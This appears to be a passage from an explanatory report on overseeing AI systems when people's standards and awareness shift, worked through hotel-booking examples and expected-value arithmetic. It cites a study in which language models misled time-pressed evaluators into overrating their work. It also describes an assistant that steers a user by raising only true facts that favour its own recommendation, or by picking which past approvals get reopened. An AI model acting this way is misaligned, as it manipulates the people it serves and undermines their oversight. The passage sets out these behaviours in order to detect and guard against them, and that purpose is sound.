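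A capable AI model might supply this substitute, because simple combinations of its internal signals often correspond to human concepts. It is harder to make the model miss what the person would miss. If some information is hidden from her, researchers could show the model only what she saw. If she sees everything but doesn't understand it, they could prompt or train the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version. *Modeling Human Beliefs* calls this the most speculative part of the proposal. AI models can write like particular people, but it is unclear whether their internal signals change to match.

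The work is theoretical and assumes that a person's values are a weighted sum of features. It also assumes that those weights stay fixed while she gives feedback, which is doubtful when the system has just shown her something new.

### Standards that change during judging

People often work out their standards while they judge. Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners grade a language model's outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria in order to grade, but grading helped them decide what the criteria should be. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs they had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand. The study was small and qualitative, so it shows that standards can drift but not how often or how far.

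Drift in an overseer's criteria can hide a preference from a learner that treats all grades alike. Suppose someone grades 100 answers that cite no sources, and decides after the fortieth that sources matter. She approves 90% of the first 40 and 30% of the rest. From her overall approval rate of 54%, the learner might infer that she hardly minds missing sources. A learner should therefore record the order of the grades and when a new criterion appeared.

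A system can also change people's judgments by pointing things out to them. *Modeling Human Beliefs* cites Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. It also cites two studies from 2024 in which training AI debaters to be more persuasive made human judges better at identifying the truth.

These results support showing critiques to overseers, but Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models could mislead evaluators who lacked time or expertise into overrating the models' performance on question answering and programming tasks. An overseer's confidence after reading a system's explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation has improved her judgment.

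A critique may reveal a flaw under a standard the evaluator already had, or it may persuade her to adopt a new standard. If she always cared about accuracy and a critique shows her a false sentence, her earlier approval was a mistake. If the critique persuades her that summaries should also mention who funded the research, her earlier approval was correct by the standard she had then. An overseer should note which happened, because each calls for a different change to the old record.

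### Which past approvals to reopen

Reopening an approval is worthwhile if the new consideration could change the verdict and changing it would still help. Suppose Alice has just learned about data sales and thinks there is a one-in-six chance that she will turn out to mind them. Reviewing an old approval takes 1 unit of her time.

| Past approval | What changing the verdict could save | Expected gain before her time |
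|---|---|---|
| A future booking at a hotel that sells data | 60 | 10 |
| A finished stay at a hotel that will delete her data on request | 12 | 2 |
| A finished stay at a hotel that has already sold her data | 0 | 0 |
| A future booking at a hotel that protects data | 0 | 0 |

She should reopen the first two. The third may still matter if the assistant learns from it. Her approval could teach the assistant that she is happy with such hotels, so the assistant should at least record that she approved without knowing about the sale.

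Alice should revisit close decisions first. A concern worth 10 could reverse her choice between two hotels if she preferred one by 5, but not if she preferred it by 40. She should also reconsider some of the hotels she rejected, because one that seemed slightly too expensive may be the best choice now that she knows it protects her data.

The system should not choose which decisions Alice reviews, because it could bring back only the approvals that went against its recommendations. A fixed rule, such as reviewing every future booking at a hotel that sells data, avoids this. Alice could also review a small random sample of the rest to check whether the rule misses anything.

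### Discounting selected considerations

An overseer should discount even a true consideration according to how someone chose it. Suppose Alice is looking at a hotel with ten features, each with an independent 0.3 chance of being a drawback. She expects 3 drawbacks. If an inspector picks one feature at random and finds that it is a drawback, Alice should expect 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 in total.

Suppose a rival hotel's agent checks all ten features and reports one drawback if there are any. The agent has a 97% chance of finding at least one, so Alice was almost certain to get such a report. She should expect only 3/0.97 = 3.09 drawbacks. The agent's report should raise her estimate by about an eighth as much as the inspector's, although both told her the same true thing.

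Alice can also learn from the agent's silence about the rival hotel. Suppose she starts with a 0.5 chance that the rival also sells data. If the agent knows the rival's policy and would have mentioned good news, its silence means that the rival sells data, but if it checked only the first hotel, its silence is not evidence either way. If Alice considered these two cases equally likely before the agent reported, the chance that the rival sells data rises to two-thirds.

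She can make this inference only after she becomes aware of data policies, so a biased source that raises a new concern also lets her question what it leaves out. She still shouldn't ignore the concern. If she can verify that hotel X sells data, she should use that fact in full and discount only what the report seems to imply about everything else.

### When to seek an independent list

An independent list of objections is most useful when one party has chosen everything the overseer hears. *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) describes a procedure for combining what several parties have noticed. Each party reports its costs or values in as much detail as it can. A mediator then tells everyone which items came up, and each party extends its report to cover all of them without changing what it said before. They repeat this until nobody has anything to add.

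In their example, one contractor knows about items a and b and estimates their costs at 23 and 41, for a total of 64. Another knows about b and c and estimates 38 and 29, for a total of 67. The first looks cheaper, but the two estimates cover different items. After the mediator combines the lists, the first contractor adds 16 for item c, which brings its total to 80. If the second adds, say, 10 for item a, its total is 77, which makes it cheaper than the first.

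Pram and Schipper prove that, with suitable payments, the parties do best by reporting truthfully, and the final choice is the most efficient one given everything any party had noticed. A standard auction in which everyone reports only once can fail to combine the parties' knowledge. Pram and Schipper's procedure still cannot find an item that every party has missed.

Two lists of concerns can give a rough estimate of how many concerns are missing from both. Suppose one list has eight concerns, the other has six, and four are on both. The first source found four of the six concerns on the second list, so if the sources find concerns independently, it probably found about 4/6 of all concerns. That implies a total of about 8/(4/6) = 12. Together the lists contain ten, so about two are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if both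 sources notice the same obvious concerns or come from similar AI models. If all six concerns on the second list were also on the first, the estimate of missing concerns would be zero, even if both sources had missed the same ones.

Alice should ask for another list only if its source is different enough from the first. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a booking has a hidden problem worth −60, and getting a new list takes time worth 1 on the same scale. If the new source would find the problem half the time, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.5, so the list is worth getting. If the source is nearly a copy of the first and would find the problem only one time in ten, the expected gain is 0.3, which is less than the time is worth. Alice should also write down her own concerns before she reads anyone else's, because another list may narrow what she thinks of.

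### Telling a wider view from a manipulated one

A true statement can raise a concern Alice hadn't considered and still manipulate her. For example, the assistant might correctly tell her that hotel X sells data but leave out that the hotel the assistant prefers does too. Alice should therefore check both that the statement is true and that the assistant applied the new concern to every option.

A useful precaution is to assess a concern separately from the choice it affects. The assistant could ask Alice how much she minds data sales before telling her which hotels sell data. Her answer then can't depend on which hotel the assistant is steering her away from. The designer could also decide which facts the assistant must report for every hotel before the assistant starts comparing hotels.

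The overseer can look for a pattern in the considerations the system raises over many decisions. If 18 of the 20 it added favoured the option it had already recommended, that alone wouldn't show manipulation, because a good recommendation should have more in its favour. But if an independent source reviewed the same decisions and only 12 of its 20 considerations favoured those options, the system is probably selecting considerations that support its recommendations. An overseer who can predict which way the system's next point will shift her view should already allow for that shift, or ask whether something other than awareness is changing her mind.

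A message that changes what Alice values is harder to judge, because she may endorse the change afterwards however it came about. She can ask whether she would still accept the new standard after hearing the best case against it from someone else, and whether she would apply it when it counts against the assistant's recommendation. If she objects to data sales only at hotels the assistant recommends against, the assistant has probably steered her choice without giving her a new standard.
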